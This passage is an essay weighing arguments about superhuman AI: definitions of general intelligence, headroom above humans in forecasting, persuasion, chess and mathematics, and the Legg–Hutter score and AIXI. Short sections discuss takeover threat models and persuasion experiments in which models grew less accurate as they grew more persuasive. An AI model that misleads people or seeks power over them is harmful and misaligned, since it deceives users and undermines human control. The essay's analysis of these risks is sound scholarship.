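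A simple case shows how tiny the fraction is. Imagine a lamp controlled by 100 switches, with a rule that decides whether the lamp is on for each of the 2^100 (about 10^30) settings. A rule without any pattern can only be memorised setting by setting, and a brain has perhaps 10^15 connections to do it with. No computer could memorise the rule either, and nobody has a reason to want to. If "general" requires this ability, nothing is general, and the word can't be used to distinguish humans from machines. LeCun and Hassabis are each right in their own sense of the word.

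Goldfeder and colleagues also use chess as an example. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, yet ordinary chess software beats him easily. They conclude that he is good at chess only compared with other people, and that our admiration for him reflects how bad humans are at the game. For similar reasons, they object to measuring AI progress against human baselines. They accept that human scores are a useful reference early on, but think that relying on them limits testing to the tasks people happen to do, even though programs that learn by playing against themselves can surpass people without imitating them.

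Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) is a proposed alternative to AGI as the goal of the field. An SAI could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. Progress would be measured by how fast a system learns new skills.

This is a sensible goal, but it brings back some of what Goldfeder and colleagues wanted to remove. Their definition still uses human performance as the standard to exceed. It also covers only tasks that have "utility", and they leave open how to decide which ones do. Like any other total, the proposed measure requires someone to decide how much each task counts, because a system may learn languages quickly and games slowly.

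They go further and argue that AI should be specialised. They rely partly on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. But most of those problems are like the lamp with no pattern, so one method can still be better than others at everything people care about. They also argue that a system that spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. That assumes that work on one task doesn't help with another, but learning to read helps a person study both law and medicine. Both specialised and general training have succeeded in practice. AlphaFold made its great advance by concentrating on protein structures, while language models trained on miscellaneous web text overtook programs designed for particular language tasks.

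### Whether intelligence is a quantity

Even a mind with only one ability might not have a measurable amount of it. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, takes this argument from the psychologist Joel Michell. According to Michell, an attribute is a quantity only if its amounts have an order and also add up, so that larger amounts consist of smaller ones. Length qualifies, since a two-metre plank consists of two one-metre lengths, but nationality doesn't. Michell complained that psychologists started building tests to measure intelligence without first establishing whether it has this structure.

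Brock applies the complaint to people who build AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Read literally, this means that multiplying the resources by ten always adds the same amount of intelligence, which makes sense only if intelligence can be measured in equal units. Brock doesn't think money can serve as that unit, because a translator doesn't become less intelligent when machine translation drives down her rates.

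Brock is right that nobody has shown that intelligence is additive, but that doesn't prove it isn't. Even without a unit, an attribute may still have an order. People could tell which of two baths was hotter long before physicists had a proper scale of temperature. Brock's argument is therefore a good one against the claim that a system is "a thousand times smarter than a human", but much weaker against the claim that it is "smarter than a human".

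Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept in an essay on the myth of superhuman AI (Kelly, 2017). He challenges readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla. He writes that a squirrel can remember the exact places of several thousand acorns for years. This probably overstates squirrels' memory, since they also find nuts by smell, but Clark's nutcracker, a relative of the crow, hides tens of thousands of pine seeds and finds many of them months later.

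Kelly rejects a single scale mostly because he sees intelligence as many types of cognition. He calls each one "a continuum", so he allows that an animal can have more or less of it. His examples show that some minds can't be ranked against each other, because each is better at something, but they don't show that this is true of every pair of minds.

### Winning on every task

Suppose three AI systems take tests in programming, writing and navigation, each marked out of 100. The last two columns give each system's average score, first with equal weights and then with 60% of the weight on programming and 20% on each of the others.

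| System | Programming | Writing | Navigation | Equal weights | Mostly programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 72 |
| B | 50 | 70 | 80 | 67 | 60 |
| C | 95 | 75 | 85 | 85 | 89 |

Between A and B, the weights decide the winner. B is ahead by 7 points if the three tasks count equally, and A is ahead by 12 if programming counts most. Nothing in the scores can settle which of them is more intelligent. C is ahead of both whatever the weights are. If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights on the three tasks, then

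C's lead over A = 5w₁ + 15w₂ + 55w₃,

which is positive for any weights that aren't negative and aren't all zero.

C's position doesn't depend on interval scales either. An examiner could stretch or squeeze the marks on any of the tests, and C would still come first on all three as long as the order stayed the same. Michell's objection therefore doesn't affect C's position. But the size of C's lead depends on how the tests are weighted. With weights that add up to 1, C could lead A by anywhere from 5 to 55 points, so we can know that C is better overall without knowing how much better.

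Someone can define superintelligence without believing in a single scale of intelligence. Bostrom's definition requires a mind that "greatly exceeds" human performance in "virtually all domains of interest", so it compares performance one domain at a time. "Greatly" still has to be defined for each domain, and some domains have better units for measuring performance than others.

The word "virtually" lets the weights back in, though usually not by much. Suppose a machine beats the best human by 20 points on 99 tasks and loses by 40 on one. If the lost task has weight w and the others share the rest, the human comes out ahead only if

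40w > 20(1 − w),

that is, if w is more than one third. Someone who still wanted to rank the human higher would have to count that one task for more than 33 times its equal share.

When abilities are unrelated, one system rarely beats another at every task. If two equally matched systems compete on ten independent tasks, a given one has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning all ten. The common factors in the abilities of people and AI models make such wins much more likely. These factors are evidence that a mind better than ours at nearly everything is possible, even if they don't provide a scale for measuring it.

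Bostrom has compared our possible future with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends on what humans do. Brock's *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026) objects that "much smarter" doesn't identify which capacities would put a machine in the humans' position. A list of tasks answers part of this objection, but it leaves open how success at them would give a machine power over people who resist it.

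### Trade-offs in brains and machines

Kelly predicts that AI systems will exceed us in many ways, "but no one entity will do all we do better". His reason is the engineering maxim that you can't optimise everything at once. A Swiss Army knife, for example, does many jobs but none of them very well. He points out that after 200 years of industry, machines as a group can outrun and outlift us, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

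The blogger Kaura replies in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* that many known trade-offs are specific to evolved brains. Brains have to save energy, and their neurons are already almost small enough for random misfiring to become a problem. Natural selection also favoured social skill, sometimes over clear reasoning. A machine can do without much of this and use the resources for other things.

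Kaura adds that trade-offs between mental abilities should make people who are good at one thing worse at others. But human abilities tend to rise together, and people with one extraordinary gift and severe difficulties elsewhere are unusual. This is fair evidence that humans aren't at a limit where any gain in one ability must weaken another, though it doesn't rule out such a limit at higher levels of ability.

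The comparison with physical machines is also weaker for software, because one program can run another, while a crane and a lathe are hard to combine into one useful device. A general system with access to AlphaFold can predict protein structures as well as AlphaFold does. Goldfeder and colleagues say a generalist could match a specialist if it had specialised parts inside it. Kelly might call the result a society of minds, but the name would make little difference to anyone competing with it.

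Kaura concedes that no mind could solve every problem, and that slow work with physical materials could hold an AI back. But to pose a serious threat, an AI would only need to be better than us at predicting and influencing the world, not at every task. Kaura admits that we don't know very well which skills that takes. An AI might have all of them even if it could never match a nutcracker's memory for pine seeds.

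## The view that many real tasks leave little room above humans

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think many important tasks have very little headroom, which is the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best possible one. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they argue that people are already near the limit at predicting and influencing the world, the two skills that Kaura thinks a dangerous AI would need.

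This view is about tasks, so it doesn't depend on how wide the human range is or whether intelligence has a single scale. For example, a mind far more intelligent than ours would still call a fair coin toss correctly only half the time.

### People with tools

Narayanan and Kapoor dislike diagrams that rank species by intelligence and prefer to compare power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Human biology has barely changed since before farming, yet modern humans can alter the planet's climate because of better knowledge and tools. Since AI is one of those tools, they compare it with people who use it, and they see no useful sense in which AI alone is more intelligent.

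They accept chess as an exception, because a person who plays with an engine's help can hardly do better than copy its moves. They attribute this to speed, which they think matters in few other tasks. When a real task needs superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and stay in charge of the rest.

Comparing AI with AI-assisted humans can hide how far AI exceeds human ability. If the AI does all the work and the person only approves it, the pair performs at the AI's level, and it would be odd to credit that to human ability. The argument therefore depends on how many tasks, like chess, leave much room above human performance. Narayanan and Kapoor expect few, because they think human performance on other tasks is often close to a limit set by chance. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at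 forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They say they don't know how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as impatience, so a small AI lead wouldn't clearly refute their predictions.

Later in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis without relying on these predictions, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote that many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, said they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly, but saw a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. Their example was a test in which AI agents wrote research papers and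 expert reviewers rejected the papers. The test shows that the agents were still worse than good researchers, but it doesn't measure how close good researchers are to the best possible performance.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to the original essay in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and thinks this will make claims about what AI can't do irrelevant. That is a fair answer to claims about the weaknesses of present systems, but self-improvement wouldn't help with tasks where chance really does set the limit, such as predicting a coin toss.

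### Irreducible error

Forecasters usually measure their accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If an event's true chance is p and the forecaster says q, then

expected score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first part is the irreducible error, which even a perfect forecaster has, and the second is the forecaster's own error. If the true probability is 70%, a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.21 and one who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22, so nearly all of the weaker forecaster's score is irreducible error.

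Chance also makes the two forecasters hard to tell apart. On each question, the perfect forecaster scores 0.07 better if the event happens and 0.13 worse if it doesn't. The average advantage is 0.01, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. They would need to answer roughly 340 independent questions of this kind before the perfect forecaster's expected lead was twice its standard error.

But an event's "true chance" depends on what the forecaster can find out. Suppose that half of the 70% events really have a 90% chance and the other half a 50% chance, and that a better-informed forecaster can tell which are which. This forecaster expects a score of 0.09 on the first half and 0.25 on the second, an average of 0.17. That lowers the floor by 0.04, four times as much as the other forecaster could gain by correcting 60% to 70%. A forecaster with a better model can also lower the floor, by finding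 a pattern in data that everyone already has.

Good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster has reached the floor. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. The crowd's probabilities generally matched how often events happened, though some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias. In the example above, someone who always says 70% is perfectly calibrated but still scores 0.04 worse than the better-informed forecaster.

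A more useful sign that a task leaves little room for improvement is that simple and elaborate methods do about equally well. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* describes its author's earlier comparison of prediction markets with polls and simple statistical models on American football, baseball and film revenue, in which the markets were barely better. If the most anyone can say about a match is that the favourite has a 60% chance, the expected Brier score is 0.24, against 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. There may be little left to learn from the information those methods share, though other information, such as a team doctor's notes, might still help.

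### Planning far ahead

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made a related argument in 2022 in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields, but think extra ability helps less as plans reach further into the future. Their main example is weather forecasting, where an elaborate model easily beats a simple one a few days ahead, but its advantage shrinks as the forecast extends further, until neither can do better than the seasonal average.

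If small errors in measuring the atmosphere double every two days, halving the initial error adds two days of useful forecast. Reducing it a thousandfold, or about ten halvings, adds only 20 days. Returns diminish quickly but don't reach zero, and better instruments, computers and models have added roughly a day of useful range per decade.

Barak and Edelman apply this to business by imagining two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and one run entirely by AI. They expect AI to be most valuable for work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or software. An AI chief executive might propose a ten-year strategy that made sense only in light of a huge number of possible moves and countermoves. They think such a strategy would rarely work, because people are unpredictable, and that a sensible board wouldn't follow it blindly.

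Barak and Edelman use scores from Swedish army entrance tests to argue that fast information processing is not the key to leadership. If it were, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored only 0.85 standard deviations above average, while men who became doctors scored about 1.2 above. But chief executives' scores rose with firm size, from 0.4 above average at firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.6 at those with 25 to 249, so ability may matter more in bigger jobs. The averages also reflect ambition, contacts and who wanted the job, and the sample contains no one far above the human range.

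Two readers raised good objections. One pointed out that an AI needs only one long-term strategy that works, so showing that most would fail isn't enough. The other objected to describing science as short-term work. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before anyone knew whether it would succeed, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof. Mathematics doesn't become less predictable while someone works on it. The returns to ability are limited by how fast uncertainty builds up, and even over a long project it may not build up much.

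### Forecasting contests

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting is easier to test than their other prediction. *ForecastBench* (2024) compares AI systems with people on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so the answers can't have been in a model's training data, as Epoch AI notes. In the first comparison, on 200 questions, expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model.

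By July 2026 the gap had almost closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters, people who had excelled in earlier forecasting tournaments. If the best system, from the company Cassi AI, were truly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a shortfall at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time (p = 0.41). Cassi's system also did better than the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off political events. In preliminary results, 17 systems were ahead on questions generated from databases of prices, conflicts and other statistics.

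The human side of this comparison is weak because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that AI systems are being compared with a fixed record of past human performance. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, it adds that developers enter new systems every two weeks, so one will eventually pass the human mark by luck. Good Judgment has an interest in the result, but both objections are reasonable, and the institute concedes the first.

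ForecastBench also gives its forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the site scored worse than they would have by copying that price, and none reliably beat it. People and AI systems could therefore tie on market questions partly because both stay close to the price. The price might be about as accurate as a forecast can be, or it might contain mistakes that nobody has yet learned to find.

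Live contests avoid the problem of the old human baseline. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly matches a team of its professional forecasters against a team of the best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question, where zero is a tie and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team against professionals |
|---|---|
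| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far too small to be statistically significant. The bots' gain since the spring could also be due to chance, so we can't tell from the table whether they are levelling off at the human level or on their way past it. Skill still makes a large difference in these contests. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

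Individual rankings vary more. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, shows a bot leading Metaculus's summer cup on 20 August, after people took the top two places in spring. De Neufville, a forecaster, doubted in 2025 that language models could compete, but he now works with an AI forecasting company. A cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects who wins.

*Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), which Good Judgment published in November, gives superforecasters a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races and the prediction market Polymarket 0.101 (lower is better). These scores count Alaska, then undecided, as a Democratic win, but the superforecasters lead either way. Nearly three quarters of the gap comes from Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, where they were more confident than the market in Democrats who won. Elections in different states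 tend to swing together, so one correct judgment about the national mood could explain all three, and therefore most of what looks like a large lead.

Some critics thought the prediction would fail by now. *AI and Its Consequences* gave a 60% chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained humans at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026, and *AI is not normal technology* counts the prediction among claims that events have refuted or soon will. The best evidence at the start of December is a tie, so the prediction has held so far. But it would be more impressive if AI had stalled well below the professionals. Language models have largely caught up, even though Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock, in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, described geopolitics as poorly suited to algorithms because its data are hard to quantify and comparable past cases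 are hard to identify.

Scott Alexander calls forecasting a great test case for Narayanan and Kapoor's view in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. If AI levels off at the human limit, he thinks they may be right about other skills too, and he expects to know within two years. AGI Friday agrees that AI will become only slightly superhuman at forecasting in the near future, but considers forecasting an exception and chess, mathematics and programming the norm. AGI Friday seems right to discount a plateau, since it would reveal little about tasks where chance matters less. But if AI forecasters moved far ahead of humans, that would count heavily against Narayanan and Kapoor, because they chose forecasting as a task where humans were already near the limit.

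Even a small advantage in accuracy can be worth a lot to someone who can use it often. A start-up founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. About 1,100 successive gains of 1% would do that. Human forecasters may be just as accurate on each question, but they can't research hundreds of markets a week. The founder didn't expect to repeat this, because his AI had already taken most of the easy profits.

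### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor insist on the condition about self-interest because subjects in persuasion experiments often lose nothing by being persuaded. In one evaluation they discuss, researchers asked people whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. In another, the AI tried to get people to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. Neither evaluation shows whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. Barak and Edelman are also sceptical, and point out that greater intelligence does little to help an adult persuade a dog to give up a bone.

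Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to meeting the condition in 2025. They ran an online quiz with 1,242 participants, in which quiz takers earned money for right answers while a persuader argued for a right or a wrong one. The persuader was either a person who could earn a bonus or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz takers chose the answer the model argued for about 68% of the time, compared with about 60% for the human persuaders, and they earned less when the model argued for wrong answers. But the quiz takers didn't know they were acting against their interests, and the human persuaders weren't trained professionals, so the result doesn't refute the prediction.

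In a much larger set of experiments published the same year, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. The gains came largely from putting more information into the conversation, and the models made less accurate claims as they became more persuasive. The models clearly had room to improve, but the experiments measured changes in stated opinion, and agreeing with a chatbot about a policy requires very little of a person.

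Confidence tricksters already persuade some people to hand over their savings. If a trickster succeeds with one target in a thousand, an AI that is no more persuasive could defraud 10,000 people by holding ten million conversations. The total harm could therefore be large even if AI can't be much more persuasive than humans in any one conversation, though banks and phone companies could still block many of the attempts.

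### Chess

Stafford reports in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that the highest rating any human chess player has reached is 2882, while the best engines exceed 3600. If human and engine ratings were on exactly the same scale, the best human in history would score about 1.5 points in 100 games against those engines. Before computers, people could not measure this gap because the best players had no stronger opponents.

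The engines themselves may be close to perfect, at least from the usual starting position. In 2020 Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind, working with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, had the program AlphaZero play itself thousands of times. About 88% of the games were draws when it had one second per move, and about 98% when it had one minute. If a perfect player drew 98% of its games against such a program and won the rest, it would score 51 points from 100 games, which corresponds to an Elo advantage of only 7 points.

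The real advantage could be larger, because two copies of a program have the same blind spots and may draw games that a perfect player would win. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan once extrapolated from the errors in human games that perfect play would rate about 3600, but engines have since passed that figure on their own rating lists. Those lists aren't strictly comparable with human ratings, but nobody now treats 3600 as the limit.

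Draughts resembles chess, but its best player had far less room above him. Marion Tinsley lost only seven games between 1950 and his death in 1995, two of them to the program Chinook. In 2007 Chinook's developers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The best possible result against a perfect opponent is therefore a draw, so a player who almost never loses does nearly as well against one as anyone can.

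### Mathematics

In mathematics, the results of autumn 2026 showed a great deal of room above previous human work. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, which adds up to a century of work without sleep. (The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up his method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.)

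Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that in November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had gone unproved since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The first version was more than 200 times as long as it needed to be, so there was room to improve even in writing out a proof that already existed.

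For its October release, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and published solutions or progress on 372 of them (about 9%). It withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Some of the problems had probably attracted little human effort, so solving one is weaker evidence of headroom than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which many of the best mathematicians had tried to prove.

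If an AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a human and an AI did it together, which is the kind of partnership they favour. They could also say that mathematics is like chess, because it rewards long calculations and its answers are easy to check. But software engineering and parts of chemistry and chip design share these features, so chess would no longer look like such a rare exception.

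Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, urges researchers to ask what they want to happen to mathematics, where most discussion is about what will happen. A better prover isn't automatically better at deciding which mathematics is worth doing, since mathematicians would first have to agree on what counts as a good choice.

The Fourier transform breaks a signal into its frequencies, and phones, scanners and radios use it constantly. The obvious method takes about n² steps for n measurements. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published a method that takes about n log n, which cuts the work by a factor of about 33 million for a billion measurements. For six decades nobody found a method whose number of steps grew more slowly. Multiplying large numbers has a similar history, and the mathematician David Harvey noted in October 2026 that experts widely believed n log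 n to be the best possible there.

OpenAI published algorithms that month that slightly beat n log n for both tasks. In November it proved that, in the standard mathematical model of such calculations, the Fourier transform takes about n√(log n) steps and no fewer. Ignoring constant factors, which could easily cancel the gain in practice, this reduces the work for a billion measurements by a factor of at most five or six. Human methods were therefore already close to the limit compared with where they had started. But experts had misjudged the limit even in a field with exact definitions and decades of effort, and judgments about the ceiling on forecasting or persuasion have much less to support them.

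### What large headroom depends on

In chess and mathematics, everything needed to find the right answer is available at the start, because the board is in plain view and a theorem follows from its axioms. An election depends on facts that nobody has collected and on decisions that voters haven't yet made. More thought can therefore keep improving results in chess and mathematics almost without limit, whereas an election forecaster soon needs more information, and chance eventually limits how accurate the forecast can be.

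A task leaves a lot of room above humans only if it provides complete information and requires many things to go right. Noughts and crosses provides complete information, but it is so easy that any attentive adult can play it perfectly. If a proof needs 200 steps and a mathematician gets each one right 99% of the time, the whole proof will be correct about 13% of the time. With 99.9% reliability at each step, this rises to 82%. A similarly small improvement on a single forecasting question barely changes a forecaster's score.

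The ease of checking answers, which Kapoor and colleagues emphasise, affects how soon AI can surpass humans on tasks that leave room to do so. A chess program gets the result of a game at once and can play millions more. A company may need ten years to find out whether its strategy was right, and by then it can't go back and try another. There could be plenty of room above the best human work in strategy, research and novels, but AI might still be slow to surpass that work because it gets so little reliable feedback.

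Agreement between different methods is a useful sign that there may be little room to improve, as it was for football results, but it can mislead when everyone relies on the same idea, as they did with the Fourier transform. Asking whether more information would help is often a better test. A doctor who reads a scan as well as the scan allows may still make a better diagnosis with a blood test, and an AI that could read a million patients' records might find a pattern in the scan that no doctor has noticed.

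Running a company involves both kinds of task. Much about the market in ten years' time is unknowable today, but scheduling, pricing and engineering benefit from exact calculation. An AI might be only slightly better than a good chief executive at long-range market forecasting and far better at the other tasks. Barak and Edelman would reply that a human chief executive can use the same AI for the calculations, so a company run by a human might perform almost as well as one run by an AI.

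## Whether the scale has a top

A scale can have a top that nobody comes near. Nothing travels faster than light, but light is about 25 million times as fast as the fastest human sprinter. Even if intelligence has a maximum, humans could be just below it or far below it.

The best-known attempt to define such a maximum is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. They proposed a single score that could in principle apply to any person, animal or machine.

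### The Legg–Hutter score

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is a program that responds to each of the agent's actions with an observation and a reward. A maze, a chess opponent and a stock market could all be environments. The score is the agent's average reward over every environment that a computer could run, with simpler environments counting for more:

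score of agent π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. The rules for writing the programs keep the total weight at or below 1, so no agent can score more than 1.

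Chilson and Schwitzgebel objected that there is no correct way to weight an agent's possible goals and environments. Legg and Hutter base their weights on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their use of a wide range of environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The rejection seems fair, because simplicity may be a good guide to which explanation is true, but it doesn't follow that success in simpler environments should count more toward intelligence.

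### AIXI

The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described several years earlier. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as possible and weights each one as the formula does. After every observation, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted it and lowers the probability of the others. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward across the environments that are still possible.

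Before AIXI has observed anything, its expected reward is the sum in the formula. It chooses its actions to maximize that sum, so by definition no agent can score higher. Another agent may still do better in a particular environment. For example, a chess program would beat AIXI in their first games, because AIXI would have to work out the rules of chess from its rewards.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that produces an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program, and some of those run for a very long time without our knowing whether they will ever stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether a program will stop. If a program could always predict this, someone could write another program that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what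 was predicted. The score depends on K too, so nobody can calculate it exactly either.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that ordinary programs can still get as close to AIXI's score as we like. The proof uses a table that lists what AIXI would do in every situation during its first steps. If later rewards count for less and less, a program with a long enough table scores almost as high as AIXI. No program can equal AIXI, so for any program, another has a higher score. For example, if AIXI's score were 1, programs could score 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on without ever reaching 1.

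In practice the tables would soon be too large to store. With ten possible observations at each step, a table for 100 steps would need about 10^100 entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

### Objections to the score

The length of a program depends on the language in which someone writes it. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in a maze and 0.1 at a card game, and another earns 0.1 in the maze and 0.9 at cards. If the shortest programs are 2 bits long for the maze and 5 bits long for the card game, the two environments contribute

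0.9/4 + 0.1/32 ≈ 0.23

to the first agent's score and only 0.05 to the second's. In a language where the card game has the 2-bit program and the maze the 5-bit one, the second agent is ahead by the same amount.

Changing the language can add only a fixed number of bits to K, because any general-purpose language can run programs from any other through an interpreter. This is the usual defence, but each extra bit halves the weight, so a 20-bit interpreter can change the weight by a factor of about a million.

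Leike and Hutter showed how much harm a bad choice of language can do. They constructed a language that gives a very large weight to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent sticks to a fixed habit, but never rewards it again once it breaks the habit. An AIXI that starts with these weights will keep to the habit unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. If the habit is a way of guessing binary digits that gets only a third of them right, this AIXI will do worse than someone tossing a coin. They also showed that, with a suitable language, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score.

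They call these languages unnatural, and nobody would choose them for a serious test, but there is no known principled way to pick a natural one. A language that seems natural when judged by one reference language may seem strange when judged by another.

The score also averages over worlds in which nobody lives. A world whose shortest program has 100 bits can contribute at most 2^−100, or about 8 × 10^−31, to the score, and a full description of our world would probably be longer than that. An agent could therefore fail completely in our world with almost no effect on its score. Such an agent would be odd, because one that learns well in millions of simple worlds will usually manage in a more complicated one, but a high score doesn't exclude the possibility.

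No one knows where humans stand on the scale either. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to make the score practical with a prototype that tests agents on a sample of random programs. The prototype can compare simple learning algorithms, but a person's score on random programs would be a poor measure of what people can do in the world they evolved for.

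### How Google DeepMind uses the score

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter wrote with 12 others, considers what might follow human-level AI. It describes a continuum that runs from AGI through superintelligence, which it defines as outperforming large groups of human experts, and ends at AIXI. The report doesn't use the score literally, but mainly to give meaning to the idea that one system can be more generally intelligent than another, and to explain why it doesn't fix exact thresholds along the continuum.

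In response to the complaint about irrelevant worlds, Genewein and colleagues suggest that one could limit the average to tasks of current and future human interest, or give those tasks more weight. A strict limit would remove many of AIXI's guarantees and bring back the problem of choosing tasks and weights, which the formula had seemed to avoid.

On the choice of language, they repeat the defence that an interpreter has a fixed length, but concede that the choice may matter in practice. They propose training AI on as much data from interesting sources as possible as a remedy. This may be good advice for building a system, but it doesn't answer the 2015 result, which Hutter himself helped prove.

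They define AGI and superintelligence by comparison with human performance and don't try to place humans on the score. They also point out that AIXI is a method of learning, so the fair comparison is with the whole method for training a language model, not the finished model. By the same reasoning, the human to compare with AIXI is a newborn baby, not Einstein.

AIXI's learning method makes the fewest mistakes possible from a given amount of data, averaged over all computable environments with these weights. It still depends on that data, so even a perfect learner needs evidence that thinking can't completely replace. This limit also matters outside the formula.

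### Energy and the speed of light

Besides the limits that come from AIXI, Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit on any superintelligence: physics, real time, physical manipulation, ignorance, complexity and logic. One of the physical limits is Landauer's principle, which sets the least energy needed to erase one bit of information. It is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin,

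1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

The brain's 20 watts would therefore allow

20 / (2.9 × 10^−21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

A brain has perhaps 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each of which passes on a signal about once a second on average. Even with the higher figure, the Landauer limit would allow about seven million bit erasures for every signal. If a signal is equivalent to a few erasures, or even a few thousand, the brain is far from that limit.

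But sending signals also takes energy. *Brain Efficiency*, an essay that defends the brain's design, estimates that the brain's wiring uses at most about ten times the minimum energy needed for signalling, given its layout. Both estimates could be right. Evolution may have left little energy to save in a brain arranged like ours, but an engineer could still choose a different arrangement or more efficient algorithms. Present chips are also far above the Landauer limit. One that draws 700 watts and makes 10^18 switches a second uses about 240,000 times that minimum per switch.

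Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and in principle a computer can do most of its work without erasing anything. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes two measures of efficiency, how much a system learns per joule and how much control over its surroundings it gains per joule. It treats Landauer's limit as a benchmark that holds only under stated assumptions about where the system ends and who resets its memory. Without those assumptions, a robot that filled its memory and left someone else to clear it could appear to beat the limit.

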